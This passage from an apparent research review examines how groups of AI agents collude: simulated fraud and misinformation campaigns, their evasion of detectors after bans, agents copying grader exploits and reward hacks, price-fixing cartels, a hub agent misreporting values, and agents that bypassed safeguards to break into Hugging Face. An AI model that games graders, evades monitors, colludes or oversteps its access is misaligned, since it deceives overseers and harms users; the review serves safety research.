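Increasing both groups tenfold, to 100 malicious agents and 1,000 users, slowed the fraud at first. After 50 steps the fraud rate was 7.4% in the larger population and 13.0% in the smaller one. After 100 steps the rates were 16.5% and 18.0%, which is 165 victims in the larger population and 18 in the smaller one. The paper describes this as convergence to similar levels of harm, but the larger population's rate was still rising faster when the run ended and might have overtaken the smaller one's.

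### How the fraud groups failed

To find out where groups went wrong, the researchers had another language model check samples of their public and private activity for 11 kinds of failure. The table shows the three most common kinds and two that concern communication between partners.

| Failure | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating steps already completed | 9% | 19% | 52% | 70% | 87% |
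| Not recognising when to stop | 3% | 6% | 15% | 30% | 43% |
| Drifting away from the task | 15% | 42% | 24% | 30% | 61% |
| Ignoring a partner's input | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Withholding information from partners | 9% | 3% | 0% | 5% | 4% |

Most of these failures were lapses by individual agents, which lost track of what they had done or kept going when they should have stopped. Only Qwen2.5-72B agents often ignored their partners. The group that defrauded the most users also made the fewest of the three common mistakes, which fits Hammond and colleagues' expectation that agents will coordinate better as their abilities improve. A leader might have helped the weaker groups by noticing repeated steps, but it could have made the same mistakes if it ran on the same model.

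The analysis is too small to support fine distinctions. It used only 20 to 33 samples per model, so DeepSeek-R1's 9% for withholding information represents three cases. The categories also come from a framework for teams with well-defined tasks, and fit fraud awkwardly. For example, a scammer who chats about hiking to gain a user's trust may seem to have drifted from the task. In a published example of a failed scam, the agent's mistake was to ask for money before it had gained the user's trust.

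### Many accounts with equal exposure

In the election and fraud simulations, groups that coordinated better also tended to show users their messages more often. This makes it hard to tell whether people respond to coordination, such as hearing the same claim from several apparently separate sources, or simply to seeing a message more often.

*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) separates these two explanations. Its simulated users write short posts and vote on each other's, and the votes affect what the platform shows them later. The attacks came from either one source or four, but users received the same number of hostile messages in both cases. The study found no reliable advantage for four sources over one.

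If this held in the other simulations, the main benefit of having many accounts would be reach. Ten accounts posting about the tap water would do more harm than one because more people would see the story, and they would lose much of that advantage if a platform limited the story's total exposure. But the result comes from one system of simulated users, and it compares numbers of sources, not ways of organising them. It also may not apply to fraud, where an accomplice can answer a victim's particular doubts. It would still be worth controlling for exposure in future comparisons of groups with and without leaders, since a leader could increase a group's harm just by making its members post more.

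## Simulated countermeasures, and whether the agents adapted to them

The researchers also tested countermeasures against the malicious agents in the misinformation and fraud simulations. All the countermeasures seemed to reduce harm, although some reductions are small enough to be due to chance. The agents changed their behaviour in response, which the researchers call adaptation. It is less clear that the changes helped the agents much, or that groups without a leader adapt better than groups with one.

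### Advice, labels and bans against misinformation

Ren and colleagues tested three countermeasures in their July 2025 study:

- **Prebunking:** simulated users received advice from the start on how to recognise false or dishonest content.
- **Debunking:** halfway through the run, the platform attached a warning to everything the malicious agents had posted.
- **Banning:** every ten steps, GPT-4 examined a group of accounts, and the platform blocked those it judged harmful.

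Labels had the largest effect. Once labels appeared, misinformation spread more slowly and the dishonest sellers' profits stopped growing. Bans came second and prebunking third. The paper shows these results in charts and gives no numbers for them in the text.

The ranking favours labels, because the simulation's software had the identities of the malicious agents and never labelled the wrong post. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a real platform would not be so accurate. A platform with that information could also ban every malicious agent at once. The label on false posts also advised users not to like, share or comment, the three actions the study counted as harm. The simulated users are language models, which may follow such advice more readily than people do.

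The prebunking test was fairly weak. The paper describes it as factual content that anticipates common false claims, but the printed prompt contains only general advice, such as to check who is sharing something and to look for evidence. *Countering Misinformation*, a review of interventions tested on people, lists psychological inoculation separately from critical thinking. Most researchers use "prebunking" to mean something close to inoculation, but the advice in the prompt resembles critical thinking. We therefore learn little from the test about warning people of a specific falsehood, such as the tap water story, before they encounter it.

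### How many malicious accounts the detector caught

The GPT-4 detector's average accuracy fell from 94.7% at the second check to 91.3% at the tenth. A detector that flagged nobody would have scored 90%, because 900 of the 1,000 accounts belonged to ordinary users.

If a check covers 100 accounts, ten of them malicious, an accuracy of 94.7% means 5.3 mistakes on average. If every mistake was a missed malicious account, the detector caught 4.7 of the ten at that accuracy, and 1.3 at 91.3%. If some of the mistakes were false alarms about ordinary users instead, it caught more. The calculation assumes that a tenth of the accounts were still malicious at each check. If earlier bans had removed many of them, a detector that flagged nobody would have been more than 90% accurate by the end.

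The detector summarised the opinions in an account's recent posts and comments, then decided whether the account was spreading misinformation. It judged each account separately and did not look for coordination. It could therefore flag an ordinary user who believed a false story. An agent that only liked its partners' posts would have no posts or comments for the detector to summarise.

### Countermeasures against fraud

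*When AI Agents Collude Online* tested user warnings, labels and bans against fraud. The researchers told some users to warn others, publicly or in private messages, whenever they were deceived or noticed an attempted fraud. The labels in this study also covered private chats, where the platform inserted an alert that the other person might be attempting a scam. For bans, DeepSeek-V3 gave each account a risk score based on its public activity, and the platform removed accounts that scored above a threshold.

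| Countermeasure | Malicious agents' model | Population fraud rate | Conversation fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | DeepSeek-V3 | 15% → 10% | 45.8% → 50.0% |
| Labels | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10% → 8% | 52.9% → 46.2% |
| Bans | DeepSeek-V3 | 15% → 3% | 45.8% → 6.7% |
| Bans | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10% → 2% | 52.9% → 16.7% |
| All users warning one another | DeepSeek-V3 | 15% → 2% | 45.8% → 12.5% |

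With 100 users in each run, bans prevented 12 of the 15 frauds by DeepSeek-V3 agents and user warnings prevented 13. Chance could easily produce a gap of up to about ten frauds between two single runs, so these two effects are probably real. They are more credible because bans also worked against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and user warnings worked almost as well when only half the users took part. The labels prevented five frauds in one case and two in the other, which could be chance. The true effects might also be smaller than those in the table, because in another run with the same models and group sizes but no countermeasure, the DeepSeek-V3 agents defrauded only 11% of users.

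Bans may have worked well because they ended conversations early. When DeepSeek-R1 played the malicious agents, 10.8% of private conversations had led to fraud after five rounds of messages, and 60.2% had after 40. A monitor that removes a scammer after ten rounds therefore prevents most of the fraud, even if it can't stop the first message.

Every account the monitor banned in ten separate runs was malicious, so it apparently made no mistakes about ordinary users. If each run had 100 ordinary users, that is no errors in about 1,000 cases, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.3%. On a platform with 100 million users, a 0.3% error rate would mean 300,000 wrongful bans. Real users also post stranger things than simulated ones, including sincere appeals for money.

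The model that played the simulated users mattered as much as any countermeasure. DeepSeek-V3 agents defrauded 11% of users when Qwen2.5-32B played them, 4% when the larger Qwen2.5-72B did, and 1% when DeepSeek-V3 did. The benefit of a countermeasure therefore probably depends on how gullible the simulated users are to begin with.

### The rise from 45.8% to 50.0%

After the labels appeared, DeepSeek-V3 agents defrauded fewer people overall but succeeded in a larger share of their private conversations. The paper calls this "a dangerous signal" and takes it as a sign that the agents adapted to the warnings, but there are at least two simpler explanations.

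One possible explanation for the rise is chance. The figure of 45.8% may represent 11 successes in 24 conversations. Twelve successes would give 50.0%, so a single conversation could account for the whole rise. In another of the paper's experiments, a DeepSeek-V3 group that had faced no labels also finished at 50.0%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rate fell.

The other explanation is that labels changed who entered private conversations. Suppose there would have been 24 conversations without labels, with 11 (45.8%) ending in fraud. If labels deterred four users who would not have paid and two who would have, 18 conversations and nine frauds would remain. The fraud rate would rise to 50.0%, even though the agents were no more persuasive and had two fewer victims.

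To find out whether the agents adapted, researchers could compare the messages the agents wrote before and after the warnings appeared and test both sets on the same users. The paper reports no such comparison.

### What counts as adaptation

A group might change its behaviour in response to a countermeasure without restoring any of the harm that the countermeasure prevented. Ren and colleagues present good evidence of a change in behaviour. After the labels appeared, their malicious agents published many more new posts than agents in runs without labels, and worded their posts and comments more carefully. The agents recommended both changes in their reflections, although the instructions printed in the paper did not cover how to respond to labels.

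There is little sign that these changes helped the agents. The paper's introduction calls traditional content moderation ineffective, and its conclusion says that such methods fail as agents adapt, but labels reduced harm more than any other measure in its tests. It is unclear whether posts written after the midpoint received labels. If they did, the agents put extra effort into posts that the platform flagged anyway. If they didn't, the agents could easily avoid the labels by writing new posts, but still could not keep misinformation spreading at its earlier pace.

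In the ban test, surviving agents received a notice that listed the banned agents and their recent actions. The notice stated that the platform had caught those agents because their harmful intentions were clear, and it instructed the survivors to avoid similar behaviour, so they did not have to work out for themselves what had gone wrong. The survivors then imitated ordinary users more closely, and the detector's recall (the share of malicious accounts it flags) gradually fell.

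This is a reasonable test of misuse, since a person running such a group could notice the bans and write similar instructions. It does not show that agents would try to evade detection without being told to. The notice also gave every surviving agent the same report of the group's losses and the same order, which is part of what a leader would do. The groups therefore had help from a central source, although Ren and colleagues offer the result as evidence that decentralised groups can adapt.

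In the fraud study, five rounds of bans each removed 20% of the malicious agents, and the survivors were told what their banned partners had been doing. Average recall fell from about 90% to 75%. Recall could have fallen even if no survivor adapted, because a detector tends to remove the most obvious accounts first, leaving those that are harder to detect. The group also began with only ten malicious agents, so if each round removed two, only two were left for the last round, and missing one would have halved that round's recall.

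Most agents in the July study also had few opportunities to show new behaviour. Each agent acted in only 2% of steps on average, so if the simulator drew agents independently, about 18% of the survivors would have acted at least once in the ten steps between checks.

Withholding the notice from some groups would help separate adaptation from these other causes. One chart caption in the July paper refers to recall "w/o Adaptation", so Ren and colleagues may have run this control, but they do not discuss it in the text.

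### The missing test of groups with leaders

Neither study directly tests the claim that leaderless groups adapt better to countermeasures. The July paper does not say which kind of group faced the countermeasures. It draws its conclusion about adapting to them only for decentralised groups, and reports no result for a leader-led group facing advice, labels or bans. It says that a shared controller limited the adaptability of leader-led agents, but this comes from the main comparison, which had no countermeasures. The fraud study did not appoint leaders.

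Either a centralised or a decentralised group could plausibly do better against countermeasures. If a platform labelled the tap-water story, a leader that noticed could redirect all ten accounts at once, while peers would each have to notice the label or learn of it from a partner. But a leader that misunderstood why the story had stopped spreading would misdirect everyone. Banning a group's leader could cripple the group, although a detector that relies on public posts cannot find a leader that never posts. The manager in Olejnik and colleagues' simulated campaign, for example, had no account on the platform.

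A fair comparison would run each kind of group with and without the countermeasure, then compare the percentage by which harm fell in each. If labels cut a leaderless group's re-shares from 1,000 to 600 and a leader-led group's from 500 to 350, the final totals would show only that the leaderless group still did more harm. They would not show that the leader-led group withstood the labels better, losing 30% of its re-shares while the leaderless group lost 40%.

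### How people respond to warning labels

In a review of the research, *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, Martel and Rand (2023) concluded that labels also work on people, reducing both belief in misinformation and its spread by an amount that depends on the label and the content. In a later analysis of 21 experiments with 14,133 participants, *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024), they found that labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing of them by 24.7%.

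Studies of X found larger effects on sharing. X attaches "community notes", crowd-sourced fact-checks, to some misleading posts. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* estimates that reposts fell by 46.1% and likes by 44.1% after a note appeared. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* examines 237,180 posts and their reposts, and estimates a 61.2% drop in shares. It also warns that a note may arrive after the period when a post spreads fastest.

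None of these reductions is as complete as the halt in profits in the simulated shop. Buying a product is different from sharing a post, so the comparison is loose, but it adds to the suspicion that simulated users follow labels more readily than people do. Real platforms also label only some false posts, and experiments with people have found that this can make the unlabelled ones seem more accurate. That could benefit a group that responded to labels by writing new posts.

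Labels also seem to affect people's beliefs more than their behaviour. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels reduced belief in the claims behind AI-generated images by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, but reduced willingness to share them by only 0.15 and 0.11. The effect on commenting was too small to distinguish from zero.

Research with people gives less encouraging results for user warnings than the fraud simulation does. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) compared warning labels from a platform, fact-checkers, other users and an AI tool. All four reduced trust in false posts, but labels from other users had no significant effect on people's intention to share them. User warnings could still work against fraud, because trust may matter more than sharing when the aim is to stop someone from sending money. A colluding group could also post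 false warnings about honest users, which the fraud study does not report testing.

The human studies help to show how closely simulated users resemble real ones. They provide no evidence on whether malicious agents adapt, because they did not involve a group of AI agents trying to get around the labels.

### How researchers detect coordinated accounts

Both simulated detectors checked whether an individual account looked harmful. Researchers who study real influence operations more often look for accounts that behave in suspiciously similar ways. Weber and Falzon (2021), in *Temporal Nuances of Coordination Network Semantics*, describe the usual method, which links two accounts if they share the same post or web address within a set period. Accounts with many links form clusters, which an investigator can examine.

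Accounts can also be linked by evidence other than re-shares. *Coordinated Information Campaigns on Social Media* (2023) combines evidence from content, timing and network structure. To compare timing, a program can list how often each account posted in each period, or some other measure of its activity, and calculate the cosine similarity of two lists. The result is 1 if both accounts divided their activity between the periods in the same proportions, and 0 if they were never active in the same period. *Socio-Linguistic Characteristics of Coordinated Inauthentic Accounts* (2023) counts accounts as coordinated on this measure if they score above 0.99, a cut-off it describes as arbitrary.

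Such methods need enough activity to compare. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) excludes accounts that took part in shared re-posting or replying fewer than ten times, and acknowledges that this leaves out some coordinated accounts. The agents in the July study acted so rarely that they would probably fall below that limit. Slow activity can also be hard to detect. *Towards Detecting Inauthentic Coordination in Twitter Likes Data* (2023) reports that a method that looks for bursts of simultaneous likes did badly with paid accounts that spread their likes over a longer time.

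Detecting coordination also does not show that it is malicious. Fans of a band or supporters of a strike may share the same posts within an hour. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) notes that researchers have had good results in detecting coordination but only limited success in separating harmful from harmless cases. The simulated detectors, by contrast, judge what an account says without considering who it works with. A platform would do better to combine the two approaches.

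### The traces that each kind of group would leave

How a group is organised should affect which of these methods can find it. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025), for example, suggests that repeated use of very similar text may indicate central messaging. The table extends this reasoning to other traces. Its entries are predictions based on how each kind of group works, and neither Shanghai study tested them.

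| Trace | Leader who gives orders | Peers who know one another |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Similar phrases in many accounts soon after an order | Wording that converges gradually as agents copy what succeeds |
| Timing | Bursts of activity, if the leader can activate many accounts at once | Actions that follow a post's visible success |
| Re-shares | Concentrated on the posts the leader selects, including strangers' posts | Concentrated on partners' posts |
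| Change of tactics | Many accounts change together | Changes pass from one account to another |

These differences between centralised and decentralised groups could disappear in practice. A leader can give each account different words and a different time to post. Peers that read each other's reflections might change tactics together, as if following an order. Ten copies of one model may also write alike whether or not they have a leader. A platform also cannot see orders sent outside it.

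Re-shares are probably the most dependable sign of coordination among peers. In Orlando and colleagues' election simulation, campaign agents mostly re-shared each other's posts, even when they did not know who their teammates were. A group could hide this pattern by boosting its own members less often, but it would lose some of the reach that made coordination worthwhile. A leader could avoid the pattern with less loss of reach by having its accounts promote sincere believers, such as a real parent worried about the water.

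Ren and colleagues suggest that platforms could look for communities of malicious agents, but they based their own clusters on the agents' reflections, which a real platform could not read. Researchers could instead run standard detection methods on the simulator's records of posts, likes and re-shares to find out whether groups with leaders or groups without them are easier to catch.

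## Experiments in which agents colluded without being told to

The agents in the platform simulations had a harmful goal from the start. Other researchers gave agents an ordinary goal, such as proving theorems or making a profit, and in some cases told them not to cheat. Some agents still copied each other's cheating, shut out rivals or fixed prices. How often this happened depended heavily on the model and on small details of the set-up. Most of these groups had no leader, so the experiments mainly show whether collusion can begin without one.

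### A cheat that spread through a shared library

In September 2026, Google DeepMind researchers published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. They had set out to study how a large group of agents collaborates. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents had a public bulletin board, direct messages and a shared library. Whenever an automatic grader accepted a proof, the system copied it into the library for all the agents to study.

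The agents were also competing, because each problem closed permanently once one of them had an accepted proof. Their instructions prohibited any attempt to bypass the grader and warned that cheating would earn nothing. Only the grader enforced this rule.

The group proved 37 conjectures in about an hour. A stuck agent then found a flaw in the grader that let it pass off a trivial statement as a proof of the real conjecture. Less than half an hour later, the grader had accepted "proofs" of all 34 remaining problems.

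The system automatically published accepted work, so the agent that found the flaw did not need to tell anyone. Other agents opened the false proofs to look for good techniques, worked out why the proofs had been accepted, and saved the method in their own notes. The Indian Express reports that agents also shared the method in direct messages.

Nine agents cheated without hesitation, and five cheated after first refusing. One of these five reasoned that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff", because others had cheated without consequences. Another 24 opposed the cheating, and the remaining 62 never noticed it.

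Some agents opposed the cheating, though nobody had asked them to. One audited the library and warned three others that the proofs were empty. Another confirmed the flaw in a test file, declined to exploit it, posted a public warning and filed a bug report. Others organised a boycott, or demanded that the organisers cancel the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems. The agents sent their complaints to an address they believed reached the organisers, but nobody read the messages until the run was over.

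Whether the cheating was collusion is debatable. The cheaters competed for the same problems, and their method mostly spread in ways that required no agreement between them. Sharing it in direct messages comes closer to collusion. *Colosseum* describes collusion in cooperative teams as coordination towards a secondary objective that differs from the team's main one. The accepted proofs alone are not enough to establish whether the cheaters were coordinating in this way.

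### What a single case can support

The DeepMind case shows that agents can start cheating, and learn to cheat from each other, even when their instructions prohibit it. It does not show how often this happens. The 14 cheaters shared a library and may all have learned from one agent's discovery of the flaw, so they cannot be counted as 14 independent cases. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but gives no figures.

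The case also had no control run in which the agents lacked the library or worked alone. Several agents might have found the flaw separately, so we can't tell how much sharing increased the cheating.

The researchers nevertheless argue against cutting off communication. Other agents discovered and reported the cheat through the same channels that spread it, and the researchers expect agents without legitimate channels to set up hidden ones. Some evidence supports the second point. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes 18,000 posts on a German message board by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and used the board to communicate during a web-retrieval task. The agents in the Hugging Face attack also improvised channels. These incidents show that agents sometimes get around restrictions, but not that restrictions make cheating worse.

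In the DeepMind run, open channels seem to have helped the cheaters more than their opponents, since the cheaters took every remaining problem. But the two sides had very different powers, because a cheater received credit immediately, while an objector could neither remove a false proof nor reach a person who could. Of the 38 agents that noticed the cheating, 24 opposed it, so a vote among them to strike out the false proofs might have succeeded.

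The researchers propose roughly this kind of remedy, drawing on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources. The Indian Express lists their recommendations as graduated sanctions (penalties that increase with the offence), collective-choice rules (which let participants help make the rules), and communication channels that people can monitor. The researchers also argue that repairing the grader would not be enough, because agents looking for flaws have the advantage of speed and persistence.

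These ideas are plausible, but the case does not test them. Self-government could also fail if most agents that noticed a cheat preferred to use it. Since the complaints went unread, a simpler first step might be to have someone read them while the run can still be stopped.

### What makes agents copy a cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides many of the missing comparisons. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

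Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that kept a shared record of members' submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. The first cheats therefore seem to have come from this hint about grading rather than from having teammates.

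Seeing a teammate's cheat was by itself enough to make three models cheat much more often. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% with GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments, from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Labelling a cheat as rejected did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

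The table shows how several other responses affected cheating by GPT-5.6 Luna agents. The rows come from separate experiments, so their starting rates differ.

| Response | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| A note that an audit reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater | 96% | 68% |
| An honest agent's note in the shared record, beside an accepted cheat | 96% | 93% |
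| One warning in the team chat, beside an unlabelled cheat | 64% | 21% |
| Two warnings in the team chat, beside an unlabelled cheat | 76% | 3% |

Chat warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat. In a direct comparison, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the record labelled the cheat as accepted, and 20% if it had no label. Vaid suggests this is one reason the objectors in the DeepMind run failed, since the grader had already accepted the false proofs when the objectors raised the alarm. The audit result is also relevant to the proposal for sanctions, because a public reversal and penalty reduced copying but about two thirds of the agents still cheated.

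Vaid then planted one cheating agent in each of 12 leaderless networks of 256 agents. Every agent saw six neighbours' code from the previous round, without labels. On one programming problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose only to 12%. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Whether cheating spread depended on the task, as none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

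Some agents in these networks cheated before any neighbour had. Another experiment suggests that seeing honest teammates fail can push agents towards cheating even if they haven't seen anyone cheat, which may explain this. In that experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those that saw an empty record.

Several features of the study limit how far its results generalise. It is a single-author preprint, and about 80% of the agents ran on one model. The first cheat was usually planted, and honest agents could never pass the faulty tests, which probably produced more cheating than ordinary work would. The differences between models may also not carry over to other settings. According to Vaid, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that Claude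 Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Hu and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that a coordinator would solve the problem. They used training to bring out cheating in one coding agent, and the cheating then spread to other agents, including stronger models. Cheating could lead a system to send more tasks to the agents that cheated, and cheats could survive when the system combined several candidate answers. A coordinator that judges agents by test scores might therefore favour the ones that cheat.

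Tests of single agents would miss much of this. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that a group can have dangerous properties that none of its members has alone. For example, GPT-4.1 rarely cheated until it saw a teammate succeed by cheating.

### Alliances among competing agents

Agents can copy a cheat without any agreement between them, but Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for closer cooperation. Their paper, *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, covers 15 risks, most of which are failures other than collusion. The International Conference on Machine Learning lists it as *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*.

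In one setting, agents A, B and C shared a single GPU, and each had to run a six-hour job and then a four-hour job. The cheap rate lasted 20 hours, which was enough for only two agents to finish both jobs, and none could afford to run its second job at the later, higher rate. An agent that finished a job went to the back of the queue, but it could first move one other agent to the front.

This rule made an alliance possible. A went first, then moved C ahead of B. When C finished, it could move A ahead of B in return, and A could then do the same for C again. Together they would use 6 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 20 hours, the entire cheap period, and B would never get a turn at the cheap rate.

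Agent A moved C forward in four of six trials and never did the same for B. C moved A forward in four trials and B in the other two. When moving another agent forward was free, A and C tended to take all the cheap hours. When it cost $80, A stopped helping C once A had finished its own jobs, so the alliance was temporary. The fee weakened the collusion even though the agents were unchanged.

"Alliance" may overstate what happened in some of these trials. A sometimes described C as an ally, but at other times it reasoned that the move would disrupt its competitors without affecting its own profit. The rules also gave A little else to do with the favour, since B was already next in line. The experiment shows that agents may take an opportunity to collude that the designers built in, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would look for one.

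In another setting, three sellers offered identical goods that cost 10 to make. In each of ten rounds, every seller set a price and could send a message to the others. The seller with the lowest price won the sale, and sellers that tied shared the profit. The prompts told sellers to maximise their total profit and did not mention collusion.

Suppose all three sellers charge 16. Each earns (16 − 10) ÷ 3 = 2 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 15 earns 5 that round, which is 3 more than before. But if the others respond by selling at cost for the next three rounds, it loses the 6 it would have earned in them. High prices can therefore last if sellers expect others to retaliate.

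Huang, Jiang and colleagues counted a run as collusive if prices rose over the ten rounds or stayed high. This happened in one of five runs with the basic prompt, none of five when the prompt advised sellers to value long-term returns, and three of five when it also gave them a patient, reward-seeking personality. They suggest that how often agents collude depends on their capabilities, strategies and personality. But the difference between the last two prompts is weak evidence for this. If the choice between those prompts made no difference and three of the ten runs were collusive, all three would fall in the personality group by chance about one time in 12.

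The test also does not establish why prices were high. The paper's formal definition of collusion requires that sellers deter each other from cutting prices, but the experiment measured only the prices. The collusion, though unprompted, was not necessarily tacit. The paper describes the sellers as having no explicit channel for coordination, but they could all send messages in every round.

In another test, one agent had to pass a secret number to a second while a third blocked any message that appeared to contain numbers. The agents failed in all ten runs. This is mildly reassuring about hidden messages, but the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already old by 2026. They had also been told to communicate secretly, so they only had to devise a code themselves.

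None of these three tests included a leader, so they cannot show whether leaders make unprompted collusion more or less likely. Another experiment in the paper shows a risk of central positions. A simulated drone that knew every target's value was a second drone's only source of information. The first drone misreported 72 of 128 values, with false reports in all eight runs. Its instructions put the team's score first and its own second. The result adds to the evidence that a dishonest hub is dangerous, although one agent misleading another is not collusion.

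### Fixing prices with and without messages

The clearest evidence of tacit collusion comes from pricing experiments in which sellers could not communicate. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations of sellers controlled by simple learning programs. The programs set prices based only on past prices, and learned by trial and error which price was most profitable in each situation. They ended up charging more than competing sellers normally would. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut prices too, and both then gradually returned to the higher level. This response is stronger evidence of collusion than high prices alone, because it shows that the rival's retaliation kept prices high by discouraging price cuts.

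*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports similar results from language models with no special training in pricing. The researchers told the models to seek long-term profit and did not suggest collusion. Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of the prompts affected how high prices went, so it is hard for a company to know in advance whether its pricing agent will collude.

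When agents can write to each other, some openly propose price-fixing. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, has models compete at running simulated vending machines. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel with its rivals and that the price of bottled water rose to $3. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in a later set of internal business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, although Andon Labs says this does not fully explain the difference.

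These agreements did not always last. In a test covered by Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5, which finished with the most money, also broke agreements with its rivals, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The instructions probably encouraged this, because each model's goal was to make more money than the others, and a cartel that enriches its members equally does not put any of them ahead.

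The vending tests may therefore understate how stable cooperation would be among agents that share one operator's goal. Current agents may also lack the skills to sustain cooperation. Anthropic has observed that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, but struggle when they deal with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear hierarchy. If that is partly why agreements between rivals collapse, leaderless price-fixing could become more durable as models improve.

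## How the agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face attack organised themselves

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it or to work together. About 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and most of those messages survive, so investigators could study how the agents organised themselves. The group had no appointed leader, but several agents did much of a leader's work for a day or two at a time.

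Most of the public evidence comes from two reports released on 26 August 2026. OpenAI wrote one. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, wrote the other with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on six days at OpenAI's offices, about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work and a copy of the main message board.

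### From separate tests to a shared board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a weakness in a program into a working attack. An agent proves its success by retrieving a "flag", a hidden piece of data, and its instructions allow it to use only one specified weakness. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and meant each one to work alone. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

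Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says that there are 198 that none of its models has ever solved, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these 198. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, so agents that could not solve their task kept looking for another way to pass.

All the agents downloaded software from the same internal store, and some noticed traces of the others there. Late on 8 July, an agent later known as PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help in the store. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, though they were still a small minority of the agents OpenAI had launched.

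The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But after reading the paper describing ExploitGym, they concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was not using such a check, and the agents could have passed by just submitting the flags.

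On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private data. After another agent repeated this and posted the method, hundreds switched to the attack. Over the next two days, the agents bypassed safeguards at both companies and gained control of parts of Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents took part before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

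### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it, and were less interested in stealing answers. An AI model labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they believe the two motives were often hard to separate.

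Pressure from a leader seems to have mattered less. Only 25 of the 100 agents mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help with their own tasks and hoped to find something useful.

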